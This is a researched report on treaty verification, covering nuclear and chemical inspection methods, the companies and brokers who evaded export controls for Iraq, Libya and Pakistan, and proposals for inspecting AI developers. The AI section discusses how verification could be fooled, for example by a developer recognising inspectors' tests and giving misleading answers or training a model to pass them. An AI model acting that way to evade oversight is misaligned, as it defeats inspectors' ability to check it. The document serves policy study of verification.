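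The IAEA began taking swipe samples at enrichment plants in the 1990s, after the Hexapartite project had ended. A swipe can pick up evidence of enrichment that happened weeks earlier, while looking at the pipes shows only how they are connected that day. Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* reports that delegates agreed swipe sampling was "invaluable, but not foolproof", because particles can also come from somewhere else.

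### Monitors and shared data

A monitor outside the hall can check enrichment continuously. Urenco tested one on eight cascades at Capenhurst from July 1992. It counts the gamma rays from uranium-235 in a pipe (γ) and works out the gas pressure (p) from how much of an X-ray beam the gas absorbs. The enrichment is then

E = K × γ / p

where K is a constant. Without the pressure, a large amount of low-enriched gas could give the same reading as a small amount of highly enriched gas. The monitor reports whether the gas is low-enriched or not. Because 4 percent fuel is so far below 20 percent, where highly enriched uranium begins, the measurement doesn't have to be very precise.

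Baker and colleagues, who all worked for Urenco, welcomed the monitor but wanted it to be reliable, because a false alarm would cast doubt on the whole plant. The monitor was not fully blinded, since its sealed cabinet also recorded the pressure and the amount of uranium-235. By 2009 it was in use on 22 cascades in Britain, though many of the conference delegates found it too expensive. The IAEA installed a newer type at Iran's Natanz plant in 2016, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor*.

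*The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Georges Besse II plant in France shares data from its own scales with inspectors. Every ten minutes, the operator, Orano, supplies the weights of the cylinders that feed the cascades and collect their output. The inspectors agreed not to connect directly to the scales, because more detailed readings could reveal commercial information or how the centrifuges perform. A one-way link keeps malicious code in the inspectors' system from reaching the plant.

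Software then checks whether the uranium leaving the cascades matches the uranium that went in. If Orano connected an undeclared cylinder, the flows would not balance. The operator no longer has to keep cylinders on site until the next monthly inspection, and the IAEA has cut its inspection days there by 60 percent. Euratom's inspection effort has not changed.

### Leaks, hackers and spies

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no government or plant operator had complained by 1993 that the IAEA had compromised a trade secret. The office based this claim on a single scholar, Lawrence Scheinman of Cornell University. There still appears to be no publicly known case of an IAEA or OPCW inspector stealing a company's secrets.

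The known breaches mostly involve governments and politics. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers next to the OPCW's headquarters with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of their car. The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent attack in England. In 2019 internal documents about its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, leaked, and an inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules.

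In 2012, hackers broke into an old IAEA server and published contact details for more than 100 nuclear experts. In 2025 the agency reported that Iran, a country it was investigating, had obtained and analyzed some of its highly confidential documents.

The clearest case of spying through inspections involved the UN commission set up to disarm Iraq after the 1991 war. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The commission relied heavily on experts lent by governments, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors.

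Nobody seems to have looked very hard for commercial harm, and there is no well-known survey asking inspected companies whether they lost secrets. A company might suspect a theft only when a competitor began selling a similar product for less, and by then it would struggle to prove who was responsible. It might also not want its customers to know. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that inspectors never steal secrets, but better evidence that they don't do so often or on a large scale, because frequent or large-scale theft would have given companies good reason to turn against the treaties.

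### What companies complain about

The 2009 conference brought together 77 people, including 23 from centrifuge plants. Friend, who worked for Urenco, reports that operators feared new monitoring equipment would break down or give false alarms. Some delegates were also uneasy that IAEA staff, unlike Euratom's, have no security clearance from the host country, though the summary gives no example of a leak.

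Some also thought it unfair that about three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was outside international safeguards, mostly in nuclear-armed states. Others argued that there was little point in checking declared plants ever more thoroughly, because a government that wanted to cheat would eventually build a secret one.

Chemical companies can raise their own costs by hiding too much. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that, without careful planning, a company might build an expensive cover for a machine it could have turned around or moved to another room.

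### Tests that settle one question

The most protective of these methods use a test that reveals only the one fact inspectors need. Researchers have taken this idea furthest for nuclear warheads, whose designs are even more secret than those of centrifuges. In 2014 a group led by Princeton physicists proposed a way for inspectors to confirm that a warhead matches one they have already accepted as genuine, without learning anything about its design.

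The inspectors pass neutrons through both warheads and count how many reach detectors on the other side. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly preloads each detector with counts. If a real warhead lets through 600 neutrons at one point and 200 at another, the host preloads 400 and 800, and both detectors end up at 1,000. A fake that lets through 300 at the first point gives a total of 700 there, so the inspectors know something is wrong.

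The host could try to preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead, so the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead. A host that has prepared one set for a fake has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping it in five rounds.

A test like this works only if both sides trust the equipment and have chosen the right thing to test for. A monitor that looks for highly enriched uranium will not detect an operator secretly making extra reactor fuel. At Georges Besse II, inspectors still make unannounced visits, partly to check that the shared data are genuine, and an inspector walking through the hall may notice something that nobody thought to test for.

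## When the controls were evaded, what part did private companies play?

Inspectors check what happens inside a plant, but the companies that helped secret weapons programmes most did so by selling goods. A firm could pass every inspection at home while its chemicals or machine tools went to a government building a weapon. Export controls are supposed to prevent this by requiring a company to get a licence from its own government before it ships certain goods abroad. Companies and brokers repeatedly evaded these controls from the 1970s to 2003, and in some of the early cases no control existed.

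### The firms that supplied Iraq's poison gas

More than 200 foreign suppliers, including private companies, brokers and government agencies, provided important technology, equipment or materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. That count comes from *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq imported about 95 percent of the precursor chemicals for its poison gases. Foreign contractors designed most of the plants that made the gases, but did not design them as weapons plants. The chemical programme operated behind the front of a state pesticide enterprise (United Nations, 2006), so a supplier could believe, or claim to believe, that its goods were for farming.

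In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum, an American oil company, sold Iraq 500 tons of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient also used to make mustard gas. The sale was legal because Belgium had no export controls on chemicals at the time. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair*, reports that the company thought the order normal for farm chemicals, while a senior pesticide researcher in the US government doubted that farmers used thiodiglycol at all. Phillips stopped deliveries in 1984 when it learned that Iraq was using mustard gas, and a Belgian newspaper revealed the sale two years later. When a member of the European Parliament then asked about export controls, the Belgian economics minister replied that TDG, the usual abbreviation for thiodiglycol, stood for "tertiary diglycol" and needed no licence, although Belgium had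 required a licence for thiodiglycol since June 1984.

In March 1984 a UN investigation confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and several governments began to require licences for exports of precursors. That August, West Germany also began to require licences for exports of equipment suited to making poison gas. According to the White House (1991), the rule was mainly a response to Karl Kolb, a German company that was equipping Iraq's chemical weapons complex at Samarra. Karl Kolb went to court over its blocked shipments and won. In March 1991, just after the Gulf War, prosecutors in Darmstadt indicted 12 people and another company, Preussag, over exports for Samarra. JTA's *Three German Firms to Go on Trial for Helping Iraq Produce Poison Gas* reports that the case against Karl Kolb's executives and others relied on testimony from the companies' own employees.

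A licence didn't guarantee much scrutiny either. The US government licensed exports to Nassr, an Iraqi state enterprise that bought equipment for extending the range of Iraq's missiles. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, some of the applications for these exports never went to the State or Defense Department for review.

Once controls were in place, Iraq bought through chains of brokers. A broker in a third country would supply a false end-user certificate, the document that names who will use the goods and for what. Freight companies would reship the goods until they reached one of Iraq's neighbours. UNMOVIC found that Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors this way.

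### Frans van Anraat

One of the brokers was Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman with a company in Switzerland. In the 1980s he sold Iraq 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). Iraq made it into mustard gas, which it used on Iranians and on its own Kurdish population. American export licensing should have stopped part of this trade. Some of the thiodiglycol came from Alcolac, the company whose Baltimore plant later hosted a trial run of OPCW inspections. The shipments left the United States as if bound for customers in Europe, then went on to Iraq through the Jordanian port of Aqaba. American customs officers uncovered them, and in 1989 Alcolac pleaded guilty to breaking export law.

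Italian police arrested van Anraat that year at the Americans' request, but a court released him and he moved to Baghdad, where he lived until the 2003 war. Dutch police arrested him at the end of 2004. Prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and in war crimes for his sales between 1986 and 1988. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* records that the court acquitted him of the genocide charge but convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009.

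Van Anraat also had to repay €540,000 in profits, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*, a notice from Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented 17 victims of the gas attacks. His sentence was far heavier than those other European suppliers received, because the court punished him for what Iraq did with the chemical rather than for a customs offence.

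### A German company that Iraq secretly half owned

UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* notes that Iraq also bought stakes in its suppliers to evade controls on technology. H+H Metalform was a small German maker of flow-forming machines, which press thick metal tubes into thin, strong ones for rockets or centrifuge rotors. In 1987 German banks refused to lend it the money it needed to fill its first Iraqi order. An Iraqi front company provided the money and secretly took half the shares, according to *H+H Metalform*, a case study on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group.

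Over three years, H+H filed about 20 export applications for missile equipment and parts, all giving a civilian use. It listed Scud missile parts as fasteners for milk separators, and parts for a larger rocket as fish-processing equipment. When the Iraqis first talked of making milk separators, H+H recommended a nearby company that already made the components, and the head of the Iraqi delegation laughed.

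The German licensing office had fewer than 100 staff for about 100,000 applications a year, and none of them knew about missiles. It kept replying that the goods needed no licence. Officials found out in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, when they seized an H+H shipment at Frankfurt airport. An employee had packed literature about a space programme with the aluminium parts by mistake.

The two owners of H+H received prison sentences, one of two years and ten months and the other of two years and six months. The maximum was three years, and each served less than two. H+H had taken about 48 million marks of Iraqi business, and the owners had collected another 16 million in commissions. The judges partly blamed the licensing office, and accepted that the owners had reason to think the government was turning a "blind eye".

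H+H did more damage by introducing Iraq to Walter Busse and Bruno Stemmler, who had worked on centrifuges at MAN New Technology, a German company that made them for Urenco. In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a stack of classified papers 20 to 30 centimetres thick, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. Iraq had been struggling with an old American design and switched to the better German one. The case study estimates that without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq would probably have had plants by the mid-1990s that could make enough enriched uranium for several bombs a year. That estimate assumes a great deal would have gone right, because Iraq hadn't yet produced any significant amount when the war began.

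Export licensing does little to stop an engineer who carries drawings onto a plane. MAN's secrecy rules and the threat of prosecution should have stopped Stemmler, who had fallen out with the company over pay, but did not. A colleague, Karl Heinz Schaab, sold Iraq designs for a more advanced centrifuge and some rotors. The full extent of this help came out only after Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, more than four years after UN inspections began. Busse and Stemmler died before anyone could charge them. A German court convicted Schaab of treason and sentenced him to five years in prison, but he went free because the judges counted each month he had spent in a Brazilian jail as three, according to exportcontrols.info.

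### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

Libya bought a whole factory from the German company Imhausen-Chemie. The company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, accepted a $150 million contract in 1984, supposedly for a plant to make medicines and insecticides. TIME's *West Germany* reports that he admitted realizing soon afterwards that the plant was for nerve gas. He went ahead and made $12 million in profit.

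The company built a real factory in Hong Kong and called it Pharma 150, which was also the name of the project at Rabta in Libya. Suppliers could then ship pipes, cooling equipment and electrical gear on orders that seemed to be for Hong Kong. A trader in Antwerp allegedly falsified freight papers. A ship whose declared destination was Hong Kong picked up chemicals in Antwerp and took them to Tripoli, according to Zanders. Nearly 30 German companies took part, and many of the sales needed no licence at the time, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*.

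International inspectors were already visiting the West German chemical industry. The federal government reminded parliament that West Germany was the only country that had opened its chemical industry to regular on-site checks by an international body, the arms control agency of the Western European Union, a defence alliance (Bundesregierung, 1989). The inspectors' job was to confirm that nobody made chemical weapons in West Germany, and nobody did. It did not cover what Imhausen built in Africa.

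Export licensing should have caught the project. In July 1985 the West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen had a secretive project in Hong Kong and that the real destination might be Libya. The licensing office checked its files, found that Imhausen had never applied for a licence, and apparently did no more. The law also allowed companies to export know-how for a chemical plant without a licence, and allowed German engineers to help build poison gas factories abroad. The government added that its customs service had about 15 million export shipments a year to watch.

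In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, the American senator Jesse Helms (1989) counted 24 reports on Libyan chemical weapons from the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, between 1980 and the start of 1989. He thought officials knew their superiors didn't want to hear accusations against exporters. But many of the reports were vague and some were wrong. For five years the BND believed Libya made mustard gas at a different site, and it withdrew the claim only in October 1988.

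The affair became public in early 1989, when American officials gave their evidence to the press. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government at first rejected the accusations. Under German law, prosecutors could charge Hippenstiel-Imhausen only with export and tax offences, and he received five years. Three of his colleagues got between 10 and 16 months, with one sentence suspended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. In Belgium, police could arrest the Antwerp trader for fraud and forgery, but not for the shipments themselves.

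The West German government owned one of the industrial groups involved, Salzgitter. According to Helms, a Salzgitter subsidiary assigned 45 engineers to design the plant. The subsidiary first denied having drawn up the plans and said its deliveries were for Hong Kong, but evidence later emerged that its staff had discussed the building work in Libya with Imhausen.

### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 the firm lent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to help translate German centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with the designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers, and soon ran the country's enrichment programme. A Dutch court sentenced him in absentia to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because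 the authorities hadn't properly served the summons.

Pakistan then bought from the same suppliers. One Dutch company sold it thousands of high-strength steel tubes for centrifuge rotors against the Dutch government's advice, arguing that the control list did not cover unfinished tubes. A British factory sold it the electrical converters that set a centrifuge's speed, and Britain added these to its control list only after a question in Parliament in 1978. According to exportcontrols.info, Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that the programme had bought mainly through front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore, which added 15 to 25 percent to the price.

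By the late 1980s Khan's contacts were selling centrifuge technology to Iran. Libya began buying in 1997 and eventually ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Pakistan could not spare that many, so the network had private workshops make the parts.

| Where | What the workshops made or supplied |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Aluminium centrifuge parts, which the company said it thought were for the oil and gas industry |
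| Turkey | Motors and power supplies, partly from European components |
| South Africa | Piping to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges |
| Dubai | Orders, payments and onward shipping |

Dividing the work among workshops was the network's main protection. No workshop made a complete centrifuge, and several of the parts looked like ordinary engineering work. Malaysia had no law controlling exports of such goods, so an exporter there could have declared them truthfully without breaking any rule.

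American and British intelligence had sources inside the network. In October 2003 they asked the German owner of the ship BBC China to divert it to Taranto in Italy, where officials unloaded five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed a container of Turkish parts, which reached Libya the following March. Libya had been talking to Britain and the United States about its weapons since early 2003, and gave up its programmes that December. The documents and equipment it handed over identified many of the suppliers.

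Few people in the Khan network were punished severely. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the day after his televised confession in February 2004, and the government kept him under house arrest until 2009. Malaysia held the network's Dubai organizer for four years without trial and charged nobody at the local factory that had supplied the network. A German engineer was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. South African courts gave two men long suspended sentences. Three Swiss engineers from one family, the Tinners, had also helped the CIA. They served no more time after their conviction in 2012, and by then the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence.

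### What governments changed

Most of the changes to the controls were responses to particular scandals. The Australia Group, which first met in 1985 after the gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, is an informal arrangement among countries that license the same chemicals and equipment, each under its own law. In early 1990 its core list had nine chemicals, and governments circulated a warning list of 41 more to companies. Germany, embarrassed by Rabta, began to license all 50 that February. The CWC later banned sales of Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

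When the world learned how Iraq had bought its centrifuge programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group already had a list of specifically nuclear goods, such as reactors. In 1992 the group's members agreed on a second list, for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. It includes flow-forming machines, electrical converters and the special steel for centrifuge rotors.

Buyers can get around a control list by ordering something just outside it, as Pakistan did with its unfinished tubes. Catch-all controls, which many countries adopted in the 1990s, require a licence for any product if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer wants it for a weapon. An unlisted control unit for Rabta would have needed a licence under such a rule. Catch-all controls depend on the exporter's honesty or the government's information, and H+H would presumably have lied under them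 too, but a false statement is easier to punish when the law covers the goods. Germany raised its maximum penalty for export offences from three years to ten in 1990, and introduced penalties of up to 15 years for helping to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even abroad.

These clubs bind only their members, and Malaysia was not one of them. In April 2004, six months after the BBC China's diversion, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every country to outlaw private trafficking in such weapons and to control exports, transit and brokering of related goods. Malaysia passed its own export control law in 2010. The resolution has a committee that reviews governments' reports, but no inspectors.

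The Additional Protocol's quarterly export reports let the IAEA compare what a country says it owns with what others have sold it. The reports cover equipment made specifically for nuclear use but not the dual-use machines that can make it. A German report would have listed centrifuge rotors from H+H but not the machine for making them. Malaysia had no protocol in 2003, so it didn't have to send the agency these reports.

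### How well the repairs work

Iraq provides the best evidence that licensing can hurt a weapons programme. It acknowledged to the UN that the controls of the late 1980s left it short of precursors and equipment for chemical weapons, and it failed to buy the fermenters it wanted for biological ones. The brokers kept goods coming, but at much higher cost. The controls had these effects even though Iraq's government was rich and had a determined purchasing network, the control lists were short, and many countries ignored them.

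Recent prosecutions show that people still use the old methods. According to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2019), a law firm's bulletin, a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies in 2019 of breaching EU sanctions by sending Syria 168 tons of isopropanol, a common solvent and an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. In 2016 an American court sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, to nine years in prison for helping to send Iran more than 1,000 pressure gauges of a kind that centrifuge plants need. O&W's *German court rules* describes a businessman who received seven years for supplying a Russian arms company. He carried part of a chemical shipment in his luggage on a passenger plane and also exported two presses that can make rocket parts.

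From 2016 to 2023 a man in the United States ordered products by posing as a member of a university biology laboratory, and an employee in the university's stockroom passed them on for shipment to China. The man got more than three years in prison. The Justice Department praised the supplier, a subsidiary of a German company, for disclosing the scheme, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Diversion Using Falsified Export Documents Yields Jail Time*. The disclosure is encouraging, though the scheme had gone on for seven years.

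These cases involve only people who were caught, so they can't show what share of illegal sales the controls stop. Sentences in Germany and the United States are clearly heavier than they used to be, but governments still protect their companies in other ways. The Bundesregierung's *Deutsche Zulieferungen an die Chemiewaffenprogramme in Irak und Syrien* (2015) includes a claim by left-wing members of the German parliament that the foreign ministry had refused to name the firms that helped build Syria's chemical weapons programme, because of the possible consequences for them.

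### Who ran the programmes

| Case | Who ran it | Outside suppliers | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, chemical and nuclear | Government | Mostly private companies, many of them European | Gas attacks on Iran; inspections after the 1991 war |
| Libya, chemical and nuclear | Government | Imhausen and others; Khan's network | Western intelligence; Libya's own disclosures |
| North Korea, nuclear | Government | Khan's network, for some centrifuges | IAEA analysis of plutonium samples in 1992 |
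| Iran, nuclear | Government | Khan's network | An exile group in 2002 |
| Syria, chemical and nuclear | Government | Trading companies; North Korea, for a reactor | Gas attacks; Israel's bombing of the reactor in 2007 |
| Russia, Novichok agents | Government laboratories | None known | A Russian chemist in the 1990s; the attack in England in 2018 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | A private religious movement | Ordinary Japanese chemical dealers | Its own attacks in 1994 and 1995 |

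Iraq's use of gas broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but no treaty in force had banned Iraq, Libya or Aum Shinrikyo from making it. South Korea's small uranium and plutonium experiments would add another state laboratory to the list. So would Iran's chemical work, if the American government was right to declare Iran in breach of the CWC in 2018. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* traces Iran's main suppliers to China, India and Russia.

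Aum Shinrikyo is the only case in which private people made the weapon for their own use. The movement set up front companies, bought its precursors inside Japan and built a sarin plant on its land near Mount Fuji. Its members killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway the following March. The CWC was not yet in force, but its routine inspections would hardly have helped, because the plant was not on any list of factories. Police had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the site months before the subway attack, but had not raided it by the time of the attack. Stopping a group like this is a job for national police, and the CWC's main contribution is to require every member country to make such weapons work a crime.

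In all the other cases a government wanted the weapon, and in most of them private companies sold it some of what it needed. This pattern may partly reflect which cases were discovered. Intelligence services watch hostile governments far more closely than ordinary chemical companies, and most of these programmes came to light because somebody used the weapon or an insider talked. A company that made a few kilograms of nerve agent for a private buyer might never appear in a table like this. Because inspectors visit declared plants, a government also has good reason to hide a weapons programme elsewhere.

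Private ownership seems to have made some of the suppliers easier to recruit, because they needed money. Imhausen was struggling to survive when it signed contracts with its Libyan go-between in 1986, banks had turned H+H down, and Schaab's firm was in trouble. A state laboratory with a secure budget would not have faced the same pressure. But Salzgitter was state-owned, and Khan ran a government laboratory (how much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales is still in dispute). North Korea's government helped Syria build its reactor as a matter of policy. It was not going to prosecute that sale, whereas West Germany could put its exporters on trial once it decided to. West Germany had authority over all of these exporters throughout the 1980s, and a licensing law for chemical plants from August 1984, but it had too few expert staff and, for several years, little interest in investigating.

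Private suppliers were also among the inspectors' best sources. They kept invoices and contracts outside Iraq, where its government couldn't destroy them, and according to UNMOVIC, inspectors used this information to identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Inspectors investigating the biological programme traced a supplier from the original packaging of materials they found in Iraq. The supplier told them the types and amounts of bacterial growth medium it had sold, and they used the figures to press Iraq until it reluctantly admitted parts of the programme in 1995. Some other suppliers and their governments refused to talk, and those that cooperated handed over their most sensitive records only after seeing that the inspectors could keep them secret.

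## What could inspectors check at a private AI developer?

No treaty limits which models a company may train, so international inspectors have never checked an AI developer for treaty compliance. Researchers have worked out what such inspectors would look for, often by adapting methods from chemical and nuclear inspection, and have begun testing some of the tools.

### What would show a breach

An AI treaty might limit the size of training runs, ban certain research, or forbid developers to release a model before it passes safety tests. Inspectors would need different evidence to check each of these rules.

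Training size is the easiest to define. Developers measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have evidence of a breach if they found that a developer's chips had done much more work than it declared, or if they found a large group of undeclared chips.

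The draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This research leaves less evidence because a new training algorithm takes up almost no physical space. Inspectors would depend on code, experiment records and the people who did the work. To detect banned research, the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers.

To check compliance with a rule on safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use is one that passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that they couldn't do this just by trying the company's public product. The company might recognize the inspectors and give them misleading answers, and a model used only internally wouldn't be available to the public.

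Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization RAND, divide the inspectorate's job into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared chips ran no other large job, and that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration. A cheater would exploit the weakest check, so all four need to be strong.

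They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The human methods could start with little preparation, but without much more research, a determined state could probably get round the technical ones.

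| Method | Stage at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| International register of AI chips | Idea |
| Declaring large training runs | The US government collected similar information in 2024 |
| Certificates signed by the chips | A limited version exists |
| Rerunning samples of the work | Research, with known weaknesses |
| Secret tests on a secret model | Piloted in 2024 and 2026 |
| Visits, seals and cameras | Routine in nuclear plants, untried for an AI treaty |
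| Interviews and whistleblowers | Established in other fields |
| Detecting training from electricity use | Simulations and small experiments |

### Registering chips and data centres

An inspectorate would start with a list of chips, much as the IAEA starts with a list of nuclear material. Owners would report where their advanced chips were, and inspectors would check random samples from the time the chips were made until they were scrapped. People with only a few chips could be exempt. The supply chain would make this easier, because many of its steps involve only one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

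Chips already sold are a bigger problem. One estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of a single model, the H100, at 1.5 to 2 million. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, police and intelligence agencies would look for these chips using sales records, company reports and electricity use, with challenge inspections where necessary. Suppliers' records also helped UN inspectors in Iraq.

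*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. The closest match to the nuclear stocktake is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility low because it needs an international body with the power to demand it. Of the three tools that the paper discusses in detail, the highest rated is a public database of news, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool, and the database is the easiest to start but proves the least. It could point inspectors to a suspicious building, but they would still have to go in and count the chips.

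### Declaring training runs

The developer would next declare each large training run before starting it. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, companies would at first only notify their government. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does.

In January 2024 the American government used the Defense Production Act to gather information privately about frontier AI development, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never completed it. A government can evidently require its own country's private companies to report to it without nationalizing them, although this requirement depended on an administration that wanted it.

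A declaration that inspectors could fully check would also include the model itself, its training data and its code. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want computers to check them and release only the result.

### Checking the declared work

The chips themselves could record what they run. Some already have security features that let them run only approved software and sign a digital certificate of what they ran. Inspectors could compare these certificates with the declaration. But the developer keeps the chips in its own building and may have years to tamper with them. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this type. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip.

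Inspectors could also rerun parts of a model's training. The developer would save copies of the model along the way, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches on computers they trusted and check whether the results roughly matched. If a developer falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 stretches, inspectors who reran 60 would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch. They would still have to recognize it, and a developer might be able to invent results that pass the test.

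*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a third method, which doesn't require trusting the chips. Recording equipment would be placed where the data centre connects to the outside world. For all traffic in and out, it would store the time and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The method doesn't help with chips at an undeclared site.

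### The OpenMined trials

Testing a model for safety is awkward because the developer doesn't want to hand over the model, and the inspectors don't want to reveal their questions, since the developer could train the model to pass. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a solution that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried in 2024.

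The two sides kept the real model and questions on their own servers and exchanged made-up versions. A researcher wrote the test using the made-up versions, and both sides read the code and approved it. The real model and questions then went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a protected area of computer hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The enclave sent out only the agreed results and then shut down. Writing and approving the test took most of the 28 minutes, even with everybody on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds.

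The trial rehearsed the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for a secret model, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues warned that large groups of enclaves might leak information through the timing of their messages, and that they had not yet found a way to hide the model's design from the tester.

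Harack (2026) is more optimistic, writing in *AI Verification* that the approach "could be applied at scale today." GPT-2 and five rows of data are limited evidence for that claim. Harack restricts it to commercial secrets, and thinks it would be foolhardy to assume the current technology could withstand a serious attack by the United States or China.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with real secrets, in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, each put unpublished questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. NIST, the American standards agency, is also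 working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' secrets.

The 2026 trial is the best evidence so far that a private company can let a foreign government's institute test a commercial model without handing it over. But Google volunteered, Singapore is a friendly country, and Flash-Lite was not Google's most capable model. The test also couldn't show whether Google had other, undeclared models.

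Someone also has to vouch for the enclave, as Nvidia and Microsoft did in the 2024 trial. A Chinese inspectorate is unlikely to accept the word of two American companies. Other organizations could vouch for it instead, but both sides would have to trust them.

### Visits to the data centre

Inspectors on site could count the chips, look for hidden rooms and unmetered power cables, and check the seals on monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit during construction, as the IAEA does.

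*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal from Uppsala University, would make site visits secondary to remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and found that permanent inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They therefore propose a new agency to continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Its inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and make further visits when something looked odd or a member state asked.

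Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a Utah plant owned by the company Hercules, and American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory. The arrangement lasted 13 years. Hercules was a defence contractor that depended on the government for this work, so the American government had more influence over it than it would over a typical AI company. Still, the United States let its main rival station inspectors at a private company's gate, which is more than it accepts under the chemical or nuclear inspection systems.

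The Uppsala proposal would also let unusual computing data set off a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would work only if false alarms were rare.

### Asking the staff

A secret training run would be hard to hide from the people who worked on it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for some well-known models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
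|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies counted contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centres.

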